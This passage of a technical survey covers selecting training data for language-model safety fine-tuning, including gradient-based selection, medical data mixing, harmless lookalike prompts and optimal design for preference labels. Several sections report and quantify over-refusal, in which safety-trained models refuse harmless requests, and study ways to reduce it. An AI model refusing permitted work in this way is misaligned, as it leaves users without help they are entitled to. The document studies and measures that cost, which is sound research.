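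LESS took 48 GPU-hours to compute gradients for its 270,000 candidates at four saved copies of the model. Once these gradients were stored, selecting data for a new target took less than a minute. At the same rate, a pool of 5,000 would take just under one GPU-hour, plus the preliminary training run. SEAL has to train its weights before fine-tuning begins. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this took 14 hours on four GPUs, nearly as long as the 16 hours it took to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on all the data.

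Selection scores often transfer between models. Mistral 7B reached 61.7 on a multilingual question-answering test when trained on data selected using Llama 2 7B's gradients, 60.3 with data selected using its own, and 56.9 with random data. SEAL weights learned on the 2.8-billion-parameter model also worked for Merlinite. Using them to select 80% of the data improved safety by 15.7 points, compared with 5.0 for a random 80%. In the one-example experiments, refusals written by four different models restored safety about equally well.

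Xia and colleagues expect transfer between two models to work when the dot products between example gradients are roughly the same in both. The direction of a refusal gradient seems more likely to match across models than its size, which depends on whether the model already refuses the prompt. In the UnsafeChain experiment, prompts that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed on were of little help to the smaller models. A developer can therefore use a small model to find a varied set of candidates, but should measure failure rates on the model it will train.

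## Spending part of the budget on harmless examples

The selection methods described so far mostly choose refusals, and over-refusal often rose as attack success fell. A developer can limit this by using part of the budget for harmless prompts with helpful answers. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones correct over-refusal most directly, while ordinary task examples mainly protect the model's other abilities. Including these lookalikes usually reduces safety somewhat, so the developer has to decide how many to use.

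### How refusals teach surface features

If every training example is a refusal, the model can fit the data without learning what makes a request harmful, either by refusing everything or by refusing any prompt in the same style as the training prompts. Suppose a very simple model has three weights, one that applies to every prompt, one to role-play and one to harmful intent. It refuses when the weights that apply to a prompt add up to a high total. Training on a refusal of a harmful role-play prompt raises all three weights by one unit, while training on a helpful answer lowers each weight that applies to its prompt by the same amount.

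| Training examples | Ordinary request | Harmless role-play | Harmful role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One refusal and one ordinary task | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One refusal and one lookalike | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary task removes the general tendency to refuse, but the model still associates role-play with refusal. The lookalike removes both the tendency and the association. It also lowers the harmful prompt's score the most, which is why lookalikes tend to raise attack success.

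In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real models. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless content remained. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open it and retrieve them legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and 96.4% of much looser paraphrases. When harmless training data carried 80% of the weight, it refused 71.4% of the rewritten prompts and 45.4% of the looser paraphrases.

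Training on as few as ten harmful prompts can make a model stop answering many harmless ones. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten harmful prompts from the R1-ACT dataset. The model had answered every harmless XSTest prompt before training, but afterwards it failed to answer 56.2% of them. With training on the full dataset of 959 examples, which includes harmless prompts, the figure was 18.8%.

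### Finding and writing lookalikes

The easiest source of harmless lookalikes is an existing collection. *FalseReject* (2025) provides about 15,000 for training, with answers, across 44 categories. Gupta and colleagues took theirs from WildJailbreak and generated four answers to each prompt with the model they were about to train. If at least one answer wasn't a refusal, they kept the prompt and trained on that answer. They kept about 91% of the prompts, so nobody had to write new prompts or answers.

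A developer can also write a harmless lookalike for each harmful prompt, as Xue and colleagues did. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes useful rules for such pairs. Both prompts should be direct requests of 12 to 14 words that share a subject and key nouns. The harmless one should avoid protective phrases such as "security measures to prevent", because models recognise these as safe and almost never refuse them. Without such phrases, models refused roughly 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts.

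As with refusals, the model learns little from examples it already handles correctly, in this case lookalikes it already answers. Refusal training changes which lookalikes it answers, though. The untrained model rarely refused prompts like the filing-cabinet one, which includes the word "legally", but the model trained only on refusals always did. So it makes sense to train once on the refusals, see which lookalikes the model now refuses, and spend the budget for harmless examples on those.

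### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that contrast with them. Developers need both sets, because a model that never refuses would get a perfect over-refusal score. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that one model trained on a fixed refusal refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts but only 76.0% of the harmful ones. The test also needs a classifier that detects refusals, because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a harm classifier correctly labels a needless refusal as safe.

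With 250 prompts and a refusal rate of 10%, chance can move the result by nearly four points in either direction. Newer tests are larger. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts and a smaller subset that is still hard for strong models. FalseReject has a human-checked test set of 1,100 prompts, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 1,539 prompts on each side of the boundary between harmful and harmless.

A model that does well on XSTest may still over-refuse other harmless prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated new borderline questions and found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between models' over-refusal on them and on XSTest. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. Models most often refused harmless questions about hate and discrimination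 (16.3%) and sensitive history and politics (13.3%), compared with 3.3% for illegal activities. A developer who can include only a few lookalikes should probably favour the first two topics.

### How many lookalikes to add

The share of harmless examples varies widely across published mixtures. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combines 1,800 ordinary instructions with 200 safety prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and takes a tenth of the harmless ones from OR-Bench. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites Bianchi and colleagues and suggests that about 5% refusals is often enough for safety.

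The kind of harmless example seems to matter more than the ratio. Bianchi and colleagues used ten ordinary instructions for every refusal in their largest safety mixture, and the model still refused more than half of the XSTest prompts. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safe answers to disguised harmful prompts. Adding 100 harmless lookalikes from XSTest, only one for every ten safety examples, cut over-refusal from as much as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12.0%, depending on the style of reasoning in the answers. It also raised attack success from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. The over-refusal result probably overstates the benefit of lookalikes, because the test used the other 150 harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which follow the same patterns.

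Xue and colleagues compared the two kinds of harmless data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests, using the same harmful prompts each time. The table shows averages across three tests with harmful prompts and five with harmless ones.

| Harmless data | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: harmless refused | Qwen 2.5: attack success | Qwen 2.5: harmless refused |
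|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 83.4% | 6.5% | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| About 22,000 ordinary instructions | 0.5% | 89.6% | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| 248 matched lookalikes | 4.4% | 28.5% | 3.2% | 28.5% |

The 248 lookalikes did far better than nearly 90 times as many ordinary instructions, but a better-balanced training mixture would probably have narrowed the gap. The Llama model trained with ordinary instructions refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that refusal examples dominated its training.

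Close matches also did more than loose ones to prevent refusals of ordinary chat prompts. When Xue and colleagues replaced the lookalikes with paraphrases that dropped one detail of the original, these refusals rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, though attack success on one test fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Lookalikes reduced safety more under reinforcement learning, where attack success on that test was 25.3% with lookalikes and 8.2% with ordinary instructions.

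Two other experiments used separate sources for the training and test prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of harmful prompts and added up to 915 of them to the 1,000 examples in STAR-1. Average over-refusal on XSTest fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, a modest improvement for nearly doubling the training set. *SAVeR²*, which trains reasoning models by reinforcement learning, reports a larger effect from adding FalseReject prompts. Over-refusal fell from 42% to 10% on XSTest and from 47.7% to 22.3% on average over three tests. The average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%, so average over-refusal fell by nearly nine points for each point of safety lost.

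### Selecting and mixing medical data

In medicine, the best answer to a risky question is often not a refusal. A patient who asks whether to double a missed dose of a blood thinner needs careful advice. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, worked with 100,000 patient questions and doctors' answers from an online service. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.7% of the answers as relatively safe. The researchers divided the questions into three sets:

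- 25,000 with answers that the model had revised for safety and clinicians had reviewed
- 25,000 candidates, of which 20,000 had revised answers without clinician review and 5,000 had high-risk originals
- 50,000 ordinary examples that nobody had screened

Their method, S-BDS, extends SEAL, the bilevel method from the previous section, and uses the reviewed answers as its safe examples. As in SEAL, each of the $N$ candidates gets a weight $\sigma_i$, and here the weights average 1. In effect, the selector learns which candidates are compatible with the reviewed answers, without using any risk ratings.

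SEAL can put so much weight on a few examples that it hardly distinguishes between the rest. On a general chat dataset, 5% of the examples received 42.2% of the total weight. S-BDS adds a penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma_i}{N}\log\frac{\sigma_i}{N}$$

which is lowest when all the weights are equal. This reduced the share of the top 5% to 13.5%.

The selection ratio $p$ is the share of candidates to keep. Shi and colleagues set it to 0.8 and trained on the 20,000 examples with the highest weights. Medical ability is the score on HealthBench, and the safe rate is the share of answers to a patient safety test that a judge model rated safe.

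| Training data | Safe: Llama 3.1 8B | Safe: Qwen3 8B | Medical: Llama 3.1 8B | Medical: Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.30% | 79.83% | 15.10 | 30.78 |
| Random 20,000 | 62.88% | 81.76% | 14.58 | 31.23 |
| SEAL | 64.67% | 82.62% | 18.85 | 31.32 |
| S-BDS | 69.31% | 85.62% | 19.04 | 31.78 |

S-BDS scored 6.4 points higher on safety than random selection on Llama and 3.9 points higher on Qwen. These gains are uncertain because all runs used one random seed. Dropping 5,000 candidates at random raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, even though a random subset contains about the same share of high-risk answers as the full pool. Noise could therefore be nearly as large as the benefit of selection. The ratio of 0.8 also exactly matches the share of revised answers in the pool, which a developer with real data wouldn't know.

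At each training step, the developer draws an example from the reviewed and selected data with probability $\rho$, the mixing weight, and from the unscreened data otherwise.

| $\rho$ | Safe: Llama 3.1 8B | Safe: Qwen3 8B | Medical: Llama 3.1 8B | Medical: Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.98% | 69.74% | 19.94 | 33.46 |
| 0.25 | 42.71% | 71.89% | 20.51 | 33.89 |
| 0.5 | 55.58% | 78.54% | 21.28 | 34.20 |
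| 0.75 | 64.16% | 82.62% | 20.10 | 33.19 |
| 1 | 74.68% | 86.27% | 19.80 | 33.02 |

Shi and colleagues recommend moderate weights because medical ability peaked at $\rho = 0.5$. But raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's medical ability by only 1.5 points and raised its safety by 19.1 points. The drop was probably this small because the safety examples are also useful answers to medical questions. The method also depends on 25,000 reviewed examples, far more than a small budget allows, and Shi and colleagues report no model trained only on those examples.

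### Loss of reasoning ability

Safety training often reduces a model's general performance, but recent measurements show that this loss is avoidable. The earlier *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the loss the "safety tax" and defines it as inevitable. The SAVeR² experiments compared several kinds of safety training on versions of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

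| Safety training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 68.7 |
| Alpha-Align | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a single safety score | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

Xie and colleagues measured much larger drops in accuracy on another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7% after training on STAR-1, and to 18.5% after training on short, direct refusals. The STAR-1 drop was 17 points, compared with about 4 in the SAVeR² experiments, which used the same 1,000 examples. Training settings probably explain much of the difference. Xie and colleagues updated every parameter at a learning rate of 0.00005. In their study of reasoning models, Zhang and colleagues got the best results at a tenth of that rate and saw accuracy drop markedly at higher rates.

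The form of the safe answers also affects how much capability a model loses. Zhang and colleagues found average losses of at most about five points when the answers included reasoning. When they trained on a fixed refusal with no reasoning, Qwen3-14B's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9% and a 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, though the 7-billion-parameter model lost nothing on average.

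Xie and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy without adding any examples. They had the model restate each safe answer and its reasoning in its own words, then trained it on the restated versions. For direct refusals, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 48.7%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. A developer with a small budget can do this at almost no cost.

Ordinary reasoning problems helped less in the SAVeR² experiments. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter model's training lowered its mathematics score from 93.1% to 90.6% and its coding score from 33.7% to 30.1%. The method removes the part of each safety update that opposes the average gradient of the reasoning problems, and it keeps the problems that conflict least with safety. Choosing problems this way preserves more of the safety update, but it may leave out those that exercise the abilities safety training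 damages most.

### What the rates mean for a million requests

Attack success and over-refusal are percentages of very different totals. Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. When Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard refusals alone, attack success fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. At those rates, the training would prevent 94 harmful answers and add about 275,000 refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 2,900 for each harmful answer it prevents.

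With an equal number of lookalikes in the mix, the rates were 5.1% and 14.3%. Training on this mix prevents 64 harmful answers and adds about 98,000 refusals. Leaving out the lookalikes would prevent 30 more harmful answers but add about 177,000 more refusals, or about 5,900 for each additional harmful answer prevented.

These totals depend on test prompts that may not resemble real traffic. The harmless prompts come from a dataset built for safety moderation, whereas many real users want help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. Even if refusals rose by a tenth as much in practice, that would add about 27,500 refusals. The harmful prompts were all disguised. On a set of clearly harmful requests, the same training lowered attack success from 1.1% to 0.1%, which would prevent only ten harmful answers per 1,000 requests.

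Harms also differ in severity. It could be worth accepting a huge number of needless refusals to prevent one usable recipe for a nerve agent, but not to prevent one insulting joke. A needless refusal may be a small annoyance, or it may leave someone without advice about an overdose.

### Dividing the budget

Let $N_h$ and $N_b$ be the expected numbers of harmful and harmless requests, $a$ the attack success rate and $r$ the share of harmless requests refused. Let $v$ be the number of needless refusals the developer would accept to prevent one harmful answer. The total cost to minimise is

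$$L = v\,N_h\,a + N_b\,r$$

plus a term for capability loss if the training affects it. Suppose the budget $k$ covers $n$ refusals and $m$ harmless examples, so that $n+m=k$. The value of one more example of each kind is the amount by which it lowers $L$:

$$G_{\text{refusal}} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}, \qquad G_{\text{harmless}} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

Replacing a harmless example with a refusal improves the objective if $G_{\text{refusal}}$ is larger, and the opposite swap improves it if $G_{\text{harmless}}$ is larger. When both kinds of example have diminishing returns, the rule is to stop adding refusals once the next one would help less than the next harmless example.

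For example, suppose trial runs with the same million requests show that 50 more refusal examples would lower attack success by 1 point and raise needless refusals by 0.5 points, while 50 lookalikes would raise attack success by 0.3 points and lower needless refusals by 1 point. The refusal examples prevent 10 harmful answers and add 4,995 needless refusals, so they are worth $10v - 4{,}995$. The lookalikes are worth $9{,}990 - 3v$. The two are equal when $v$ is about 1,150, and a developer whose $v$ is higher should choose the refusal examples. To account for severity, the developer can use a separate $v$ for each kind of harm.

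If the limit is money or expert time, the developer should divide each example's value by the amount of that resource it uses. This often favours lookalikes, since the model can write the answers itself and a specialist may not need to check them. The trial runs should add examples in blocks large enough for the tests to detect a difference. A one-point change in over-refusal is well within the noise of XSTest, so measuring it takes thousands of harmless prompts, preferably from the developer's own users.

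## Choosing which preference pairs to label

Optimal design theory suits preference pairs better than refusals, because the label for a preference pair isn't known in advance. The theory saves many labels in simulations, but its gains over random selection are less certain on real language models. One careful comparison found almost no gain from active selection, although it tested a selection rule that the theory gives little reason to use.

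### The Bradley–Terry model and DPO

The hidden quality scores introduced earlier are the rewards $r(x,y)$ of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, the chance that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even contest, and a gap of 2.2 means that 90% of annotators would pick the first answer.

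Developers used to fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate model. It starts from the same goal:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward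 gap:

$$u_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}$$

DPO adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that $\sigma(u_\theta)$ is high when annotators preferred $y_1$ and low when they preferred $y_2$.

### The information in one comparison

Let $a=1$ if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and $a=0$ otherwise, and let $p=\sigma(u_\theta)$. The log-likelihood of the label is $a\log p+(1-a)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient is

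$$(a-p)\,g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta u_\theta$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the first answer's implied reward minus that of the second. The information in the comparison is the average of the gradient's outer product over the two possible labels:

$$p\,(1-p)^2\,gg^\top+(1-p)\,p^2\,gg^\top=p(1-p)\,gg^\top$$

For a 90–10 pair, the expected label has a 90% chance and contributes a factor of 0.01, while the surprising label has a 10% chance and contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.09. For a 50–50 pair, the factor is 0.25 with either label, so it carries 2.8 times as much information as a 90–10 pair with the same $g$.

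But $g$ is rarely the same, and its length counts squared. A 90–10 pair carries more information in total than a 50–50 pair if its gradient difference is more than five thirds as long. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the developer can have one of these pairs labelled:

| Pair of answers | $p$ | Length of $g$ | $p(1-p)\lVert g\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals that differ by one word | 50% | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
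| Call a locksmith, or try a coat hanger first | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Call a locksmith, or a guide to defeating the alarm | 90% | 2 | 0.36 |

The first pair is a perfect toss-up, but labeling it is almost worthless because training towards one refusal and away from the other hardly changes the model. As with refusals, a pair is also worth less if its $g$ points in the same direction as the $g$ of pairs already chosen.

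The developer can compute $g$ before buying any labels, but not the true $p$. At the start of DPO the model is identical to the reference model, so $u_\theta$ is 0 and the model's $p$ is 50% for every pair. Estimating which pairs have a true $p$ near 50% requires a first round of labels or an outside judge.

The information in a label also depends on the annotator. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a reliability $c$ for each subject, which multiplies the reward gap, so the information becomes $c^2p(1-p)\,gg^\top$. Suppose a nurse is twice as reliable on medical questions as a general annotator. The nurse's label carries 3.3 times as much information on a close pair, with a gap of 0.5, but less than a tenth as much on an obvious pair, with a gap of 4, because the nurse would almost always give the same label to the obvious pair. A developer should therefore save specialists' time for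 close pairs.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the final model

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the parameters as a whole, but some errors in the parameters barely change what the model writes. The trace criterion of Han and colleagues takes this into account. It uses two matrices:

$$\Sigma=\sum_e D(e)\,g_eg_e^\top,\qquad I=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

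$D(e)$ is the share of the labelling budget that goes to pair $e$, so $\Sigma$ measures how well the labelled pairs cover each direction. The expectation in $I$ is over prompts and the model's own answers, so $I$ is large in directions where a small change to the parameters alters the output a lot.

The argument has two steps. First, if training ends at $\hat\theta$ instead of the ideal $\theta^*$, the final model's loss on the DPO goal is at most a constant times $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$. Second, with $n$ labels the covariance of the error $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ is at most about $\Sigma^+/n$, up to another constant. $\Sigma^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma$ in the directions it covers and is zero elsewhere. Together these give

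$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^+\big)$$

Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over possible values of $\theta^*$, so no other way of training on the same comparisons can do much better.

Suppose there are two parameters, each type of pair informs only one of them, and $I$ is 9 for the first and 1 for the second. If a share $s$ of the budget goes to the first type, the trace is $9/s+1/(1-s)$. D-optimal design splits the budget evenly, for a trace of 20. The best split for the final model gives 75% to the first type, which lowers the trace to 16.

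Since $\theta^*$ is unknown, the developer computes both matrices at the reference model, before any labels exist:

1. Generate more answers than needed. Eight answers to a prompt make 28 possible pairs.
2. Compute $g$ for every pair.
3. Find the shares $D(e)$ that minimise the trace across all prompts.
4. Draw pairs with those probabilities and send them to annotators in one batch.

Han and colleagues prove that this is nearly as good as knowing $\theta^*$, provided that $\theta^*$ is close to the reference model. This condition is more plausible for a model that needs a small correction than for one with no safety training. $\Sigma$ leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. At the reference model, this factor is 0.25 for every pair, so leaving it out makes no difference, but the omission matters more as training moves the model away from the reference.

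The guarantee doesn't apply to small budgets. The upper bound holds only if the number of labels exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, and if the pairs cover every direction that some comparison could reveal. A few hundred labels can't meet both conditions for a language model, so the evidence for the criterion at that scale is experimental.

In one simulation, a linear model with 12 features generated the preferences over 16 answers to each of 200 prompts. With the trace design, the gap to the best possible policy was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, a method that uses D-optimal design to learn rankings, and 58% to 61% smaller than with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. The simulation satisfies the theory's assumptions. Also, ActiveDPO normally works in rounds, so running it in a single batch removes one of its main advantages.

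The test closest to a small safety budget used 175 labels. Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive continuations of IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. In one version, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. In the other, they had 175 prompts and chose a pair from eight answers to each. The trace design gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than taking the first 175 prompts in the first version or an arbitrary pair of answers in the second. Those baselines are equivalent to random draws only if the order carries no information.

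They also tested the design on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pairs beat one trained on arbitrary pairs at every sampling temperature. But the two budgets they show in detail are 80,400 and 96,480 pairs (50% and 60% of the pool), so this result is little evidence about small budgets.

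### Choosing pairs in rounds

A developer who can go back to the annotators several times can use early labels to choose later pairs. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, do this with the gradients of the model they are training:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and have the current model write three answers to each, which makes 3,000 pairs.
2. Compute each answer's LoRA gradient, project it to 8,192 numbers as in LESS, and scale it to length 1 so that answer length doesn't drive the choice.
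3. Choose the pair with the largest $g^\top V^{-1}g$, where $V$ sums the outer products of the pairs chosen so far.
4. Update $V$ and repeat until there are 50 pairs.
5. Get the labels, train with DPO, and start again with new answers.

Step 3 is greedy log-determinant selection with gradient differences as the features. It favours pairs unlike those already labelled but ignores how evenly matched the two responses in each pair are.

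Lin and colleagues tested the method on two tasks unrelated to safety, summarising Reddit posts and answering long questions, with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B. Models trained on the pairs it chose generally earned higher rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two rival methods, though in one setting all the methods performed about equally. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final answers, so the test shows how fast each method learned that reward model's preferences.

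They also found that the best data depends on the model. One of three preference datasets worked best for one version of Gemma 2B and worst for another, although the two versions differed only in their earlier fine-tuning. Data selected using one model may therefore work poorly for another.

D-optimal active learning can also include the factor $p(1-p)$ by estimating $p$ from the labels so far. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) cites a version for DPO by Kveton and colleagues, with a worst-case bound on the error in the estimated reward gaps. Zhao and Jun compared D-optimal selection with other rules on Anthropic-HH, using features from a fixed 2-billion-parameter model and collecting labels in batches of 50. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated reward gap, started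 slowly and caught up. This matches the shift from coverage to uncertainty in image classification.

Their own rule combines the two. For each pair, it takes the half-width of the confidence interval around the estimated reward gap, subtracts the size of the gap, and picks the pair with the largest result. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has a gap of 0.5, give or take 1. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the preferred response is already clear. The second runs from −0.5 to 1.5, which leaves the preference in doubt. A rule based only on width would choose the first pair because its interval is wider. The combined rule scores the pairs −1 and 0.5 and chooses the second. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the other methods did.

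This rule is meant to predict every preference correctly, including those between two nearly equal answers. Getting such a pair wrong hardly matters to a developer, because either answer would have been fine. The trace criterion measures the final model's loss directly, so it avoids using labels on pairs where the choice doesn't matter. But no experiment has compared the two on the same language model.

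### A null result against random selection

The strongest evidence for random selection comes from Oh and colleagues. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers throughout training. Their active method first picks the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, $|u_\theta|$. The table shows their harmlessness results, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's answers to the reference model's. The accuracy change is the average change, in points, across seven general benchmarks.

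| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Llama 3.2 3B | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Beaver | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
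| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Each method has the higher win rate in six of the 12 rows. With the two stronger judges, Skywork and GPT-5-mini, random selection leads in five of six rows. On general instructions with three GPT-5 judges, it leads by 4.3 to 6.5 points.

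Active selection looks best where random selection made the model's abilities collapse. For Gemma 2B with the Beaver judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, which suggests that one run failed badly and the others were fine. Active selection avoided this collapse, and Oh and colleagues suggest it may be useful for stabilising fragile models. But it didn't always prevent large losses. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma 2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. With the DeBERTa judge, Llama lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random.

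The extra selection time lengthens each round from 9 seconds to 181. This is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels but a minor one when specialists do, because they take far longer than three minutes to read 50 pairs of answers.

This null result applies to one heuristic, not to optimal design in general. A large margin means the model already strongly favors one response. At a margin of 3, $p$ is 95% and the factor $p(1-p)$ is only 0.045. Such a pair is valuable if it has a long gradient difference or if the model strongly favors the wrong response. Lin and colleagues found that a similar margin rule did worse than random selection on Llama 2. They suggest that large margins reveal mistakes early in training, when the estimated rewards are poor, but later mostly identify pairs the model already ranks correctly.

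### Labels from a biased judge

A model can label pairs far more cheaply than people can, but its labels may differ from theirs. A developer might compare the model's labels with human labels on a random sample of pairs and correct for its errors. This correction can fail once the developer chooses pairs instead of sampling them at random, because errors that cancel out in the random sample may not cancel out in the chosen pairs.

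Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, include the bias in the design. They model a human's preference as $\sigma(X^\top\theta)$ and the judge's as $\sigma(X^\top\theta+W^\top b)$, where $X$ holds the differences between the answers that people care about, $W$ holds those that sway only the judge, and $b$ is the size of the bias. The useful information about human preferences is

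$$A-C\,D^{-1}C^\top$$

where $A$ is the apparent information about $\theta$, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap.

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs, and the safer answer is always one unit safer and one unit longer. These labels can't show whether the judge prefers safety or length. If each comparison counts as one unit, $A$, $C$ and $D$ are all 10, and the useful information is $10-10\times10/10=0$. If the safer answer is instead one unit shorter in five of the pairs, $C$ is 0 and all 10 units remain. Refusals are often shorter than harmful instructions, so a developer using a judge should look for pairs that break this pattern.

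Du and colleagues choose pairs to maximise information weighted by its effect on the final policy, much as the trace criterion does. They tested the method on public comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret, given in thousandths, measures how far the resulting policy falls short of a reference fitted to human preferences.

| How the pairs were chosen | Regret | Human preferences predicted correctly |
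|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted, bias ignored in selection | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Policy-weighted, bias included in selection | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Including the bias lowered regret by 29.1% relative to the matched design that ignored it, and by 18.9% relative to D-optimal design. It predicted human choices only negligibly better than random selection, by 0.05 points. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was much worse than random selection on both measures.

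This method needs more data than the label counts include. Du and colleagues learned the features of the judges' bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which they didn't count towards the budget. They also show that with too little earlier data, the simpler design that ignores the bias can do better. A developer with only 100 human labels and no earlier comparisons of this kind would have trouble using the method.

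### When a rare error is severe

A win rate counts every comparison equally, so a model that gives slightly better answers to 999 prompts and a usable poison recipe to one wins 99.9% of its comparisons. Bradley–Terry rewards also capture severity poorly. Under this model, annotators choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and practically always when it is 50, so their labels barely distinguish a bad answer from a catastrophic one. Severity has to be measured another way, such as with a separate rating.

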